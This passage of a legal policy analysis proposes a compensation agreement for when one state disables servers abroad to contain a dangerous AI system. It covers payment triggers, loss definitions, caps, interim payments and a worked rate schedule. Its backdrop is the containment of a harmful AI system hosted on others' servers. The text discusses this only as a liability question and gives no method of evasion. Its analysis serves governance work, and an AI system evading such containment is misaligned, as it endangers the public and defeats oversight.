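Tran sees promise in pooled compensation for cross-border AI harm, but doubts that rival governments will cooperate closely enough to create it. She also asks why public money should support private technological risk. That objection is stronger against a fund financed by taxpayers than against one financed by an industry levy. She deliberately limits her proposals to harm to outsiders, leaving aside the losses of companies that develop, own or deploy AI systems. An operator that only rented out the servers doesn't clearly belong to either group, so a fund's rules would have to address such operators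 explicitly.

### AI treaties

It is unclear whether any AI treaty drafted in 2025 or 2026 would compensate the owners of disabled servers. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, which is already open for signature, requires remedies for certain human rights violations involving AI. It does not set up a system to compensate for takedowns, and it does not cover national defence.

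A legal adviser reviewing a compensation clause in a draft treaty should check whether it covers lawful emergency action or only breaches of the treaty. A clause on harm from AI systems may also be too narrow, because the acting state would have caused the damage to the servers. Host states should be wary of a draft that authorizes takedowns but doesn't mention payment, because they would be consenting in advance and might find it hard to claim for losses they had accepted.

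### Choosing the terms

The most important term is what triggers payment. B should ask for payment whenever A disables servers on B's territory, whether or not A acted lawfully. A will prefer to pay only when it was wrong or went too far. They could compromise on full compensation in those cases and a lower rate when A was right and acted properly. Payment at the lower rate shouldn't require A to admit anything, or A may delay it to protect its legal position.

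The agreement also needs its own definition of loss, because the meaning of "material loss" is too uncertain. A and B could include the market value of ruined hardware, the reasonable cost of re-creating data, inspection costs and a daily amount for downtime. They could leave out lost business opportunities, which are expensive to prove and easy to exaggerate.

Fixed rates suit servers and downtime because machines are much alike. For servers, the rate should be a percentage of market value, since a fixed price per server would soon be out of date. The value of data doesn't depend on its volume, so claimants should prove what they reasonably spent to re-create it. Operators could file a list of their machines and their values each year with a neutral body. If they also paid into a pooled fund in proportion to the declared value, they would have less reason to exaggerate it.

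A may insist on a cap on compensation. At a rate of 80%, it would owe $8 billion for ruining 50,000 servers, and a cap of $1 billion would give the owners only 12.5% of what they were owed. Paying in instalments would be fairer, or A and B could reopen negotiations if the total exceeded a certain amount. Any cap shouldn't apply to an unlawful takedown.

An interim payment may be more valuable to an operator than a higher final amount. A could pay half of the estimated sum within 14 days and adjust the rest after experts have counted the machines. The agreement should provide for repayment if the first estimate was too high, and for interest if A pays late.

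The simplest arrangement is for A to pay B, and for B to pay the owners within a fixed time. The agreement should cover every owner with machines in the building, including those from C and A, since their servers are also unusable. But an agreement between governments doesn't by itself end a company's claim in a national court, so B should collect releases from the owners and their insurers before making the final payment.

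The agreement needs a separate provision for customers because the operator can't be relied on to claim losses that its contracts exclude. Small customers could receive a fixed daily sum on proof of an active account, and hospitals and other essential services could receive more. Only direct customers should qualify, because otherwise a single data center might produce millions of claims from people who merely used a customer's website.

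Recourse against the AI developer would still depend on national law, so each state should pass the necessary law when it joins the agreement. The agreement can require A and B to help each other with evidence. It should also settle how to share any money that A recovers, since the compensation may not have covered the owners' full losses.

A and B should settle disputes over the amount of damage separately from disputes over legality. Within a few weeks, a neutral expert can determine how many servers are ruined. Arbitrators can decide later whether the plea of necessity was valid and deduct any earlier payment from what A owes. Otherwise the operator might wait years for new machines while lawyers argue over whether the danger was imminent.

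### A sample schedule

Suppose A and B agree on the following rates. The last column shows what A would owe for the same losses if its plea failed and it owed full reparation.

| Loss | Agreed rate | Payment under the schedule | Full reparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined servers | 80% of market value before the takedown | $80 million | $100 million |
| Downtime | $0.4 million for each of 30 days | $12 million | $15 million |
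| Data | Proven re-creation costs, minus what ordinary backups would have saved | $9 million | $9 million |
| Customers' further losses | None | $0 | $25 million |
| Total | | $101 million | $149 million |

These rates are illustrative, and the totals leave out interest. If A's plea would have succeeded and no rule required payment for lawful action, A would have owed only $5 million without the schedule, so the schedule gives the victims $96 million more. If the plea would have failed completely, the schedule gives them $48 million less, unless the agreement lets them claim the difference.

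For A, the schedule seems like a bad deal in any single case. If A could only end up paying either $5 million or $149 million without the schedule, signing would save it money on average only if the chance of paying the higher sum were more than two-thirds. A will rarely think the higher sum that likely, particularly if no court has jurisdiction. A might still sign because it could be the host state next time, or because it also wants to encourage operators to report AI systems early. A state that hosts few data centers and has a powerful cyber agency has less to gain from reciprocity, so B may have to offer it something else, such as a fast procedure for granting permission.

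The owners would share the $80 million for hardware in proportion to their losses. The operator would get $48 million for its 300 servers, the firm from C $19.2 million for its 120, and the firm from A $12.8 million for its 80. All three would be paid much sooner than if they had to prove each loss. Customers would do worst, because the schedule leaves out their $25 million of further losses. B could add a modest daily payment for them, though it would probably have to accept a lower rate for something else.

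The flat rate for downtime is too low for the last ten days, for which A had no excuse. A would pay $4 million for them instead of the $5 million it would owe under the general rules. A and B could fix this by raising the rate once the danger ends, which would give A a good reason to reconnect the servers promptly. At $1 million a day after day 20, downtime would cost A $18 million and the whole payment would be $107 million.

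Slovakia raised a more basic objection, that payment lets states buy their way out of their obligations. Fines can have this effect. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, and more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. Governments don't behave quite like parents, but a minister might feel entitled to order a takedown because the budget already covers the compensation.

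This objection is weaker than it looks for a takedown that meets the conditions in Article 25, because A may pay nothing for one now and even a low rate would make it more expensive. The main risk is that a fixed rate would replace full reparation for takedowns that don't meet the conditions. A and B can avoid this by keeping Article 25 in force and treating the scheduled amount as only a first payment if A acted unlawfully.

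The rates would also encourage A to isolate servers instead of ruining them when isolation would contain the AI system. Ruining a server would cost A $160,000, while keeping it offline for 30 days would cost about $8,000, or roughly $267 a day ($0.4 million a day divided among 1,500 servers). The difference would be much smaller for old servers, which are worth less.

Owners will object that 80% is too little. If replacing the 500 servers with new ones costs $150 million, the schedule leaves the owners $70 million short. Part of that gap is fair because the new machines would last longer, but a company that can't borrow enough to cover the gap may go out of business.

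An owner could choose between accepting 80% quickly and proving a higher loss within six months. This would protect owners with unusual equipment, but it would make the agreement more expensive, because owners who had lost less than 80% would take the quick payment while those who had lost more would submit evidence. A and B could limit the added expense by requiring owners who try to prove a higher loss to accept the result, even if it is below 80%.

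A should get no discount if it was wrong and the AI system was never there. The owners then had no connection with the danger and gained nothing from the takedown. The agreement should require A to pay the full proven losses of the owners and their direct customers, even if its mistake was reasonable. This would follow the principle in Article 110(3) and give A a reason to check its intelligence before acting. A neutral expert would have to examine the machines, because A would save a large sum by claiming that it had found an AI system.
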